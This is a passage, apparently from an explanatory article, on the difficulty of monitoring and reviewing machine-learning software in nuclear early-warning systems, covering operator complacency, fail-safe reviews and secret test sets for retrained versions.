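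Monitoring the system would also work better for ordinary launches than for a nuclear attack. With ten missile events a day, a rise in the software's error rate from 1% to 5% would mean a mistake every two days instead of every ten. A crew that learned the right answers could notice this within a few weeks, but it could not detect a change in the error rate from a single alarm about a nuclear attack. In experiments, people also became complacent when monitoring a reliable system for a rare failure. Santoro suggests giving operators technology to help them, but they would then depend on it to alert them.

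Both proposals assume that the system is well designed. Williams wants governments to check this through fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. She writes that past reviews may have assumed that systems mostly work as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. With AI, all three assumptions may be false. A review could cover the whole path from sensor to President, including intelligence software that no launch rule mentions.

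Machine learning would make the reviews harder because engineers would keep retraining the software as foreign weapons change. A review every few years would examine only one version. Reviewers could keep a secret set of test tracks, with old false alarms, unusual launches and simulated new weapons, and require every new version to pass before crews use it. They would have to keep adding to the set, and it could test only for problems somebody had already imagined.
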